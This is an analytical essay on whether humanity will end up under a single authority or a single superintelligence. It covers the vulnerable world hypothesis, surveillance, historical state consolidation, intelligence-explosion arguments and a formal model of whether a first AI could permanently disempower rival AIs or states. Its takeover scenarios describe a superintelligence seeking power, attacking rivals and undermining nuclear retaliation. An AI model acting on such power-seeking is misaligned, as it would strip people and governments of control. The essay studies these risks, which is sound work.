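Bostrom recommends starting with modest steps, none of which requires a world authority with power over everyone. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and suppliers could check who their customers are. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Funders could prioritize protective work such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration.

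He warns that such measures would work only in some cases and perhaps only for a while. Controls on materials would fail if the ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. The measures are more promising in the first years after a discovery, when the work is difficult and only specialists in one kind of laboratory can do it. Screening those specialists could allow time to develop stronger defences.

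Defences can also eliminate a vulnerability. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building laws and fire-resistant materials. He worries that markets undersupply such protection because everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and suggests taxing AI companies for the harms they cause.

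The evidence on biology favours narrow measures for now, because an attacker still needs laboratory skill and materials that suppliers can control. Controls on software are weaker, since open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. If biological weapons came to depend mainly on software, the case for stronger powers would improve. But nobody has shown that narrow measures must fail, so the claim that the world needs a single authority remains unproven.

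### Is the danger real?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He accepted that Bostrom did not claim the world was already vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, germs, hacking and other tools let ever smaller groups do more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this for any of the harms they listed.

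Hanson's post quotes two others who doubt the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom on the survey that Sotos used, compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

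These observations fit the history of Aum Shinrikyo and Kaczynski, who achieved much less than they wanted. Cost per death is an imperfect measure, though. A reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay for a weapon's development or upkeep. And a flat record is little evidence about whether black balls exist, because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a discovery that could suddenly make mass destruction easy.

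Nielsen imagines a planet where the past would be a poor guide to danger. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin coat of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the sands alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the fire might spread wherever there was sand. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it.

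The same example shows that no length of safe history could refute the hypothesis, which is a weakness. Nielsen says that it cannot be tested in the usual sense, since it covers all possible future technologies. Even if someone invented a cheap device and ended civilisation with it, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as limited as they are. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

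A possibility that nobody can rule out may justify precautions, but it cannot support the prediction that the world must end up under one authority. Bostrom similarly says that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. Hanson adds that extreme cases are a bad basis for general rules. Too much government can also cause unlikely disasters, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh those against unlikely disasters from too little.

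### The danger of total surveillance

The remedy itself could cause one of those unlikely disasters, tyranny. Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that building one to keep in reserve would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control that a despot would only have to switch on.

This danger would last as long as the system did, and the surveillance could never end if no defence against the weapon became available. Suppose a tyrant had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of taking control of the system for good. By the formula Sotos uses for attacks, the chance that this had happened would reach one half after about 140 years. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, but any constant yearly risk would eventually bring the total chance to one half, so the system would have to become safer over time to be a lasting solution.

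Bostrom and Nielsen both suggest surveillance designs that might be safer, though neither design exists yet. Bostrom's would require several independent parties to give permission before anyone could use the system, and would reveal only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen is extremely hesitant about total surveillance and suspects there are other solutions, but he asks whether engineers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plots and protect people's freedoms. He is somewhat encouraged that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, because this means designers have barely tried the obvious improvements. Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it would otherwise be built recklessly in a panic.

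### Torres's "supersingleton"

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, extends the argument from a single authority to a single AI. Torres starts from the same fear, that new technologies are giving non-state actors unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars want states to respond by watching their citizens more closely. But Torres argues that the same spread of weapons weakens the state's ability to enforce the law, so the state may be unable to do the watching. Torres concludes that the only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. Its authority would come from a new social contract.

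Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one explains why the last agent would be an AI. It depends on states growing weaker compared with the people they police. Bostrom sees the opposite trend in the physical world, where surveillance technology steadily lets states observe more. He finds the outlook for the digital world less clear because of encryption, but notes that a camera on everyone's chest would record whatever they typed. Either view could be right, because whether better weapons outweigh better surveillance depends on whether the police learn of a plan and can act before the attack.

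Even if states weakened, a ruling superintelligence might not follow. Somebody would have to build it before an attack ended civilisation, and weak states would be badly placed to build it or to supervise a company that did. It would also have to be friendly, which Torres treats as a reason to prioritise the "control problem" of making sure that a superintelligence benefits people. Torres's conclusion is best read as advice about what humanity should try to create, since a prediction would need evidence that people will succeed in creating it.

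AI far short of superintelligence could also strengthen weak states. It could recognise a suspicious DNA order or find a hidden laboratory in satellite images. If such systems restored the state's advantage, no supersingleton would be necessary.

### Is history moving towards one state?

Bostrom considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This argument does not depend on dangerous individuals, so if it is sound, the number of top-level powers could fall to one whether or not the world is vulnerable.

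In the lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (Carneiro, 2005), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and that 193 states remained in 2005. He called the trend almost irresistible and explained it by war and geography. In the Amazon forest, a village that lost a war could move and plant its crops elsewhere. In the narrow river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the losers had nowhere to go and the winners ruled them. Villages merged into chiefdoms this way, and chiefdoms into states.

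The whole world now resembles one of those valleys, since no country can move away from its neighbours. But conquest no longer works between the strongest powers, because a nuclear-armed state can destroy its attacker. Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he is right, the process behind the trend may have stalled before uniting the last few powers. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution*, a 2005 conference paper by sociologists, however, predicts that a single world state will probably emerge eventually, and argues that the process of integration has changed as new institutions have made cooperation easier.

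Rein Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, measured the trend in a way that gives large states more weight. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used the "effective number" of states:

effective number = (total land area)² / (sum of the squares of each state's area)

Two states of equal size give an effective number of 2. If one of 11 states held 90 per cent of the land and the other ten held 1 per cent each, the effective number would be about 1.2. By this measure, the world went from close to a million political units 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. The best-fitting curve halves the number about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. A similar calculation using population instead of land reaches one around 4300.

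Taagepera also collected earlier forecasts of a world state. Raoul Naroll saw an even chance of one by 2200, Carneiro in 1978 projected one around 2300, and Louis Marano around 3500. Naroll had assumed in 1967 that some state would always be at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) gives newer estimates, as does a companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, which extrapolates from the size of the largest state alone.

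| Forecast | What it extrapolates | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Past empires | 2200 (even chance) |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
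| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Share held by the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

The dates range over more than 3,000 years, depending on what the forecaster chose to measure. The starting point is also uncertain. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, put the early number of tribes and states in the tens of thousands, far below Carneiro's half million. Taagepera warned that extrapolation is not prediction, and doubted his own curve because past empires often grew by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra where few people lived. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so a state could set a new record for size only by conquering other states or merging with them.

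### The rise in the number of states since 1945

The break-up of empires in the twentieth century appears to have reversed the trend. Taagepera's measure, the effective number of states by area, rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 24 in 1995. United Nations membership also rose, from 51 in 1945 to 193 today, but those figures exaggerate the change because in 1945 the organisation left out the defeated powers and most colonies.

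Some sociologists argue that the move towards larger powers has continued even as small states have multiplied. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* points out that each leading state has been larger than the last, from the Dutch Republic to Britain to the United States, and that international organisations have emerged. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* agrees about the direction, but notes that no empire has taken over the core of the modern system of states and that a global state may take a very long time to form.

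A reversal lasting one century cannot refute a trend of fifty centuries because, as Taagepera and Nemčok note, a hundred years has often been enough to change the number and size of states thoroughly, in either direction. For the same reason, the trend can't be used to predict the next hundred years, the period that matters most to Turchin's argument. Taagepera and Nemčok estimate in the companion chapter that a single world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring about a single authority this century therefore needs a faster cause than this trend.

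Most of the UN's 193 members could not hold out against a determined superpower, so UN membership does not show how many top-level powers there are, and neither does land area. States with nuclear weapons are harder to overrule, and their number has risen from one in 1945 to nine. By that rough measure, the world has moved away from a single authority during the same decades in which its most destructive weapons appeared.

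In a 2003 article, the political scientist Alexander Wendt gave a theoretical argument that a world state is inevitable. In his account, people and groups struggle to have others recognise them as equals, and a world without a common authority cannot guarantee that recognition. Rivalry also makes weapons and wars more destructive, so staying divided becomes more dangerous. States therefore pass through several stages of cooperation until one body holds a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. The growing destructiveness of war plays much the same part in this argument as black balls do in Bostrom's, and it raises the same difficulty. Weapons destructive enough to make unity necessary might be used before states unite, and "inevitable" is too strong because a nuclear war could end the process.

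### Would the authority be an AI?

Most of these arguments, if they succeed, lead to a government. Carneiro and Taagepera counted organisations run by people, and people would run Wendt's world state too. In Bostrom's Panopticon, AI interprets the recordings and people decide how to respond. His singleton could even be a moral code with no ruler, if its followers favoured one another so that everyone else gained by joining.

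AI could still help a government unite the world. Taagepera attributes one sudden increase in the size of states, around 600 BC, to better ways of governing at a distance. Persia delegated power to provincial governors, kept them from becoming independent princes, and sent messages quickly through relay stations. The telegraph later helped hold larger empires together. An AI that could read every report from every province might be another advance of this kind. But Bostrom notes that cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form, and rival states would presumably use AI too, to protect their independence.

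A tool like that would become Turchin's "SuperAI" only if people lost or gave up the power to overrule it. They might hand over decisions one at a time because attacks came too fast for human officers, until nobody could take them back. This is possible, but neither the vulnerable world hypothesis nor the history of states gives a reason to expect it. Only Torres's argument leads directly to a ruling AI, and it depends on states becoming too weak to prevent attacks with lesser tools.

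Police records could help decide between Torres and Bostrom on that point. If governments stopped a smaller share of serious plots before an attack as weapons became easier to make, states would be falling behind, as Torres expects. If they stopped a larger share, surveillance would be improving faster than the threat. The response to the next major biological or cyber disaster would reveal more. If governments gave an international body the power to inspect laboratories and data centres anywhere and to punish states that refused, that would be evidence for this route to one authority. If millions died and governments responded only with national laws and voluntary agreements, fear would appear to do little to unite states. And if dangerous biotechnology stayed cheap for several decades while many independent states avoided catastrophe with ordinary controls on materials, that would be evidence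 against the argument that a single authority is necessary.

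## Would the first superintelligence stop all others?

The first superintelligence might prevent a second from appearing, which could leave the world with a single authority even if fear of dangerous individuals never leads people to create one. To do this, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which the system must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. A system that could defeat every army but not prevent a nuclear counterattack would fail that test.

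Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, philosophers who compared futures with one and with many superintelligences, argue that the first system might want to block rivals because a second powerful system could interfere with its plans. Removing rivals early would help it achieve almost any ambitious goal. This reasoning applies only to systems that seek power and plan ahead. A system that a fixed amount of resources could satisfy would gain little from world domination, which is partly why the two philosophers suggest building systems with limited aims. A government that controlled an obedient superintelligence could have the same motive for blocking rivals, in which case people would still control the one remaining power.

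### The case for a fast, local explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

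He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

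Yudkowsky uses k to separate three possibilities, without claiming that AI will behave like uranium. If k were below 1, each round of self-improvement would be smaller than the last until progress stopped. If k were slightly above 1, AI would grow steadily, as the world economy has. If k were far above 1, an AI could become vastly more capable before anyone else had time to react.

Yudkowsky expects the last of these, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, which suggests that extra intelligence did not become drastically harder to add. Humans also could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its algorithms and run on more computers. The evolutionary evidence is weak, because a step that was easy for natural selection might be hard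 for engineers. He accepts this possibility but thinks it improbable.

A fast explosion would leave a single winner only if it were also local, meaning that one project pulled far ahead of all the others. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the example of a project that takes a year to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its own improvement and needs only three more months. If the leading project starts six months before its nearest rival, it will have a superintelligence while the rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

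Yudkowsky considers a much smaller lead. In his local scenario, the leader's abilities jump towards the end of the process, perhaps because it solves a scientific problem that lets it build far better hardware. It could then shut down a rival only seven days behind, or restrict its growth. In his extreme case, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and nobody else is likely to find the same trick in that time. He doesn't believe such a trick exists, but uses it to argue that if the returns on self-improvement were high enough, one system would win almost regardless of other conditions.

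### The case for gradual, shared progress

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, debated this question with Yudkowsky. According to Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson has not confirmed, Hanson thinks any one AI would be insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so most of the AI's improvements would come from outside it. Growth could still be very fast, and Hanson has predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year. On this view, developers would share in that growth, because each could gain more by selling an improvement to many others than by keeping it secret.

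Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this more gradual takeoff would be fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. If Christiano is right, the first superintelligence will have rivals that are nearly as capable.

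One AI can pull away from the rest only if its improvements don't spread to them, and the disagreement depends on whether they would. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two comparisons. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Early humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes behind their larger brains never reached the chimpanzee population.

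Today's AI developers resemble countries more than species. In his local scenario, Yudkowsky assumed that AI systems would differ too much in design to share improvements easily. But deep learning has dominated the field for at least a decade, so a method that works for one company is likely to work for others. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only months. Other parts of his scenario fit the present better, since a few companies lead the field and keep much of their research secret. Yudkowsky had noticed that open-source chess programs improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, which made him take the scenario of shared improvements more seriously.

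In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the case for expecting rapid progress without assuming a single winner. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By their estimate, the total intellectual work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Each year, the computation used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold, better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold, and improvements made after the main training added roughly another threefold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should grow very quickly, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

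They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. Their argument concerns the world's total research effort, so it doesn't show that one developer would get far ahead of the others. Several companies can buy chips and hire good engineers, and they could all accelerate together.

Critics doubt that growth on this scale will happen. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among those who think arguments for an explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth. It also mentions work by Whitfill and Wu on whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back. A million AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. A shortage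 would slow an explosion, but it could also help whoever owned the most computers stay ahead.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that several powerful AIs are more likely than one, because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and no leading developer is far ahead. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* also expects rapid growth to slow, which would help followers catch up. Both arguments are plausible, but a leader could stop its rivals before its own growth slowed, so the length of its lead matters as well as the speed of progress.

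### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express this comparison as an inequality. The paper appears to still be a draft, since it was not listed among Kirk-Giannini's publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, in June 2026. Their model uses four lengths of time.

- **Takeoff time** runs from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
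- **Lag time** is how long after the first AI's takeoff begins the second AI's takeoff begins.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and set up a defence.

An attack, in this model, is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The rival has a defence ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore prevails if

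takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

The model assumes that both systems have the same takeoff time, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the leader needs 60 days to attack and a rival needs 40 days to prepare a defence. If the rival starts 30 days after the leader, its defence is ready on day 70 and the leader wins. If it starts 10 days after, its defence is ready on day 50 and it survives. These results are the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. The leader also wins whenever attack and defence take equally long, because the rival starts later.

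This result conflicts with Bostrom's example, where the leader wins because progress speeds up towards the end. In the model, a rival with a finished defence survives however much more capable its attacker is, so changes in the pace of progress make no difference. The pace could still matter indirectly, since a more capable system would probably need less time to plan an attack or a defence.

### Two ways to use the model

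Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, but someone might have an opinion about which is longest. The leader certainly wins in four of the six possible orderings, because either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. In the other two, the attack takes longest, and the winner depends on whether the lag and the defence time together exceed the attack time. The philosophers give an example in which someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

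| Ordering, longest first | Result | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Leader wins | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Leader wins | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Leader wins | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the sum | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the sum | 0.04 |

The first four probabilities add up to 0.92, so to be consistent, this person must put the chance of a single winner somewhere from 0.92 to 1. Where it falls in that range depends on the last two rows. For instance, an attack that takes ten days fails if the lag is five days and defence takes four, but succeeds if the lag is seven days. The 0.92 follows from the assumed opinions and is not evidence that they are right.

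The second method assigns each duration a normal distribution, with an average and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples without stating the unit of time, but days would fit.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

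These results depend on the leader's average margin, which is the average lag plus the average defence time, minus the average attack time. In the first row the margin is 57 days. If the three durations are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 1² + 1², or about 3.3 days. The average margin is therefore 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader is almost certain to win. In the second row the leader is 12 days too slow on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days. It wins only if the margin is more than 2.7 standard deviations above its average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

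### What happens if the assumptions are wrong?

The simple model makes eight assumptions besides equal takeoff times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explore the first four at length and the others briefly.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the leader may attack and only the rival may defend | Little changes, since a rival that attacks leaves itself exposed and is likely to be too late |
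| Each acts as soon as it can | The leader attacks only if the likely gain outweighs the cost of failure |
| Each knows which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| There are only two systems | The leader has to defeat every rival |
| An attack works if, and only if, the rival has no finished defence | Relative capability and the shape of the takeoff could affect who wins |
| The systems interact only once | An open question, which the philosophers leave to later research |
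| Neither knows what the other has decided | The leader must allow for the rival's reaction to its plans |
| Bargaining cannot prevent the conflict | Gains from trade might persuade the leader to leave its rival alone |

Whether the leader should attack a rival can depend on how much it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 20 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, that chance would have to be above 60 per cent. If failing were no worse than leaving the rival alone, the leader would attack however small its chance of success. The philosophers conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

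Extra rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals and the results were independent, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of beating all five. Dividing its resources among the attacks would also slow each one. But if all five rivals relied on the same vulnerable software, one attack might defeat them all.

Takeoff time matters if it differs between systems. A rival that started a month late could overtake the leader if its takeoff were two months shorter. If making a system safe slightly slowed its takeoff, a careful developer could lose its lead to a careless one.

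A more serious limitation for Turchin's argument is that the model covers only conflict between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war and would need a different model. A superintelligence might disable every competing AI without becoming the single remaining agent Turchin describes, because governments would still have nuclear weapons and biologists would still have laboratories.

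### How long is the lag today?

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026. A developer typically stayed in front for about seven weeks. In Bostrom's example, if the nearest rival were that far behind, it would already be more than a month past the crossover point when the first superintelligence appeared, and would reach superintelligence seven weeks later.

Time at the top is only a rough measure of the lag in the model. Epoch AI compares AI models that developers have released or announced, and a company may have a better one still in testing. The lead changes when a rival moves ahead, but the rival may have caught up earlier or timed its release to follow a competitor's. Small differences in test scores can also change the ranking without any real difference in ability. A sudden discovery could give one developer a far longer lead than any in these two years,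 when progress was fairly steady.

How much a lag of 49 days matters depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time. In January 2026, it estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

| Capability doubles every | Capability gap after a 49-day lag |
|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate for hacking) | 1.3-fold |
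| 89 days (METR's estimate) | 1.5-fold |
| 30 days | 3-fold |
| 7 days | 128-fold |

At METR's rate, a leader seven weeks ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival can, which is unlikely to decide a war. If capability doubled weekly, the same lead would amount to seven doublings, which now take about 20 months. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn an ordinary lead into an enormous gap in capability, even if the rival stayed seven weeks behind. But the leader would have only about seven weeks to use its advantage, because by then its rival would be as capable as the leader was at the start.

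In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the leader's chance of winning depends heavily on how long its attack takes. Suppose the lag averages 49 days and the defence time 30, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 days. If an attack takes 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 30, the leader has about a 71 per cent chance of winning. If it takes 120 days on average, the chance falls to 12 per cent. These attack times are invented, and no one has evidence precise enough to choose between them, so today's short lags cannot by themselves rule out a single winner.

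### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The leading developers take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Anthropic (Jack Clark), as well as the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their involvement shows that the question deserves attention, but only measurements could show that an explosion has begun.

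In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its Claude models had led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, and someone outside the company might have rated it differently.

The share of work that Claude leads, about a quarter, does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If the index measures working time and Claude finished its share instantly, 74 of every 100 hours of work would remain, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Cutting the doubling time from 89 days to a week in this way would require AI to take over about 92 per cent of the work. This calculation ignores extra research that nobody would have had time for without AI, and it assumes that capability improves in proportion to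 the speed of research. Even so, it shows why the last tasks that still need people could limit how fast research goes.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a company's models could take over more of its daily work without getting better at the hardest research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering.

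METR's doubling time has also shortened, from about seven months when measured since 2019 to 89 days when measured since 2024. But developers were also spending far more on computing power, which would have sped up progress even if people had done all the research. The evidence suggests that AI is doing a growing share of the work, but it does not yet show that AI improves itself fast enough to make k much greater than 1, or that any one company benefits far more than its competitors.

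### Does AI favour attack or defence?

In computer security, the answer may depend on how much each side spends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that small investments tend to favour the attacker and larger ones can favour the defender. Suppose a program has 100 equally obvious flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding one the defender missed. If the defender repairs 90 and the attacker finds ten, the attacker still has about a 67 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw. If the defender repairs 99 and the attacker still finds ten, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

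AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, so it could eventually help defenders more. But defenders must install repairs before the attack, and the first superintelligence might find flaws that no earlier system could. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardened test network in less than a day, which suggests that the first stage of an attack could be very short compared with a seven-week lag. The model's definition of an attack requires much more than taking over a network, because a rival company could restore its systems from backups or start again with the same staff. Permanently stopping the company might require destroying its data centres or gaining power over the government that protects it.

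States would be harder still to disarm. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power extremely quickly or in a sudden leap, before other states could adapt, and also undermined the ability of nuclear-armed states to retaliate. If AI spread slowly through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that developed it first would not necessarily dominate.

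Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might remove the threat of retaliation, either by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or by controlling an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His argument is persuasive for a country that sees the danger coming, since decoys and new hiding places cost much less than a perfect search. It is weaker if the leader can act within weeks while its rivals need years to build new defences.

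A rival could erase a developer's lead almost overnight by stealing its model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats AI progress as a series of levels, where a decisive advantage requires a level at which an AI can dominate everyone else, even those just one level below. But current security cannot keep out the most capable state-backed thieves, so rivals could copy the leading model and catch up. A thief would still need computers to run the model and skilled people to improve it. China could probably supply both, but most states could not, so theft might leave only two or three powers at the top level.

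Theft would also become harder if the leader used its AI to improve its security. A rival that copied the system before takeoff would have almost no lag in the model's terms, but one that waited too long might never be able to steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect rival states to consider sabotaging or attacking the leading project before it finished. The leader would then have to survive until its advantage became decisive.

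A company that built the first superintelligence would depend on data centres and electricity that its host government could seize or shut off. Unless the company's AI could overcome that government, the government would probably gain the power to block other developers. One country could therefore end up in control, provided that the AI obeyed its government.

### Measuring the lead and the attack

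Changes in the lead will be more informative as AI takes over research. If a developer's lead grew from weeks to a year while its AI did most of the work, that would be good evidence for a local explosion. If AI did nearly all the research at several companies and they still overtook one another every few weeks, Hanson and Christiano would seem more likely to be right. Outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models to tell, because public releases don't always show how long a lead is.

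Tests could also narrow down the attack and defence times. Researchers could have one AI protect a simulated data centre while a more advanced AI tries to disable it permanently, and vary how much earlier the attacker starts. If defenders that started several weeks late usually survived, blocking every rival would look difficult. If attackers won even when both sides started together, the first superintelligence might need almost no lead over other AIs. These tests would provide little evidence about nuclear forces. Evidence that AI could reliably track missile submarines would be a separate and more alarming sign that a leader could disarm states as well as other AIs.

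## Could several superintelligences last, or would they merge?

If no first mover wins, several superintelligences could exist at once, and Turchin's sequence would end with one agent only if they later merged. Turchin later stopped treating that ending as settled. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) look for ways to make every AI on Earth safe, because a safe AI in one laboratory may not stop a dangerous one elsewhere. They sort these solutions by how many advanced AIs exist in the end.

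| What finally exists | How it would prevent a catastrophe | A difficulty they mention |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | A ban, or control of something scarce such as chip factories | Only a powerful world government could enforce it |
| One AI | It stops anyone from creating another | Stopping a rival project abroad could be an act of war |
| A network of AIs | The members police one another and any newcomer | It might collapse into war or shrink to a single AI |
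| Humans joined with AI | Enhanced people, or copies of human minds, run the system | A stronger AI that no longer needs humans could appear inside it |

The single AI at the end of the 2016 sequence is now one of four options, and Turchin and colleagues call the version in which the first AI seizes power "intrinsically risky". If a country expected a rival's AI to attack as soon as it was running, it might launch a nuclear strike to prevent that. Turchin and colleagues are recommending solutions, not forecasting, so they don't retract the earlier prediction, but recommending a network makes sense only if one could last.

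### A network that polices itself

Turchin and colleagues describe a "Multipolar Singleton", a network of many superhuman AIs with different goals that would trade and negotiate constantly and settle disputes peacefully. Together they would stop any AI from improving itself without limit. Because their goals would differ, a mistake in one AI's goals would not affect the rest. Even very ambitious AIs might avoid fighting by expanding into space in different directions.

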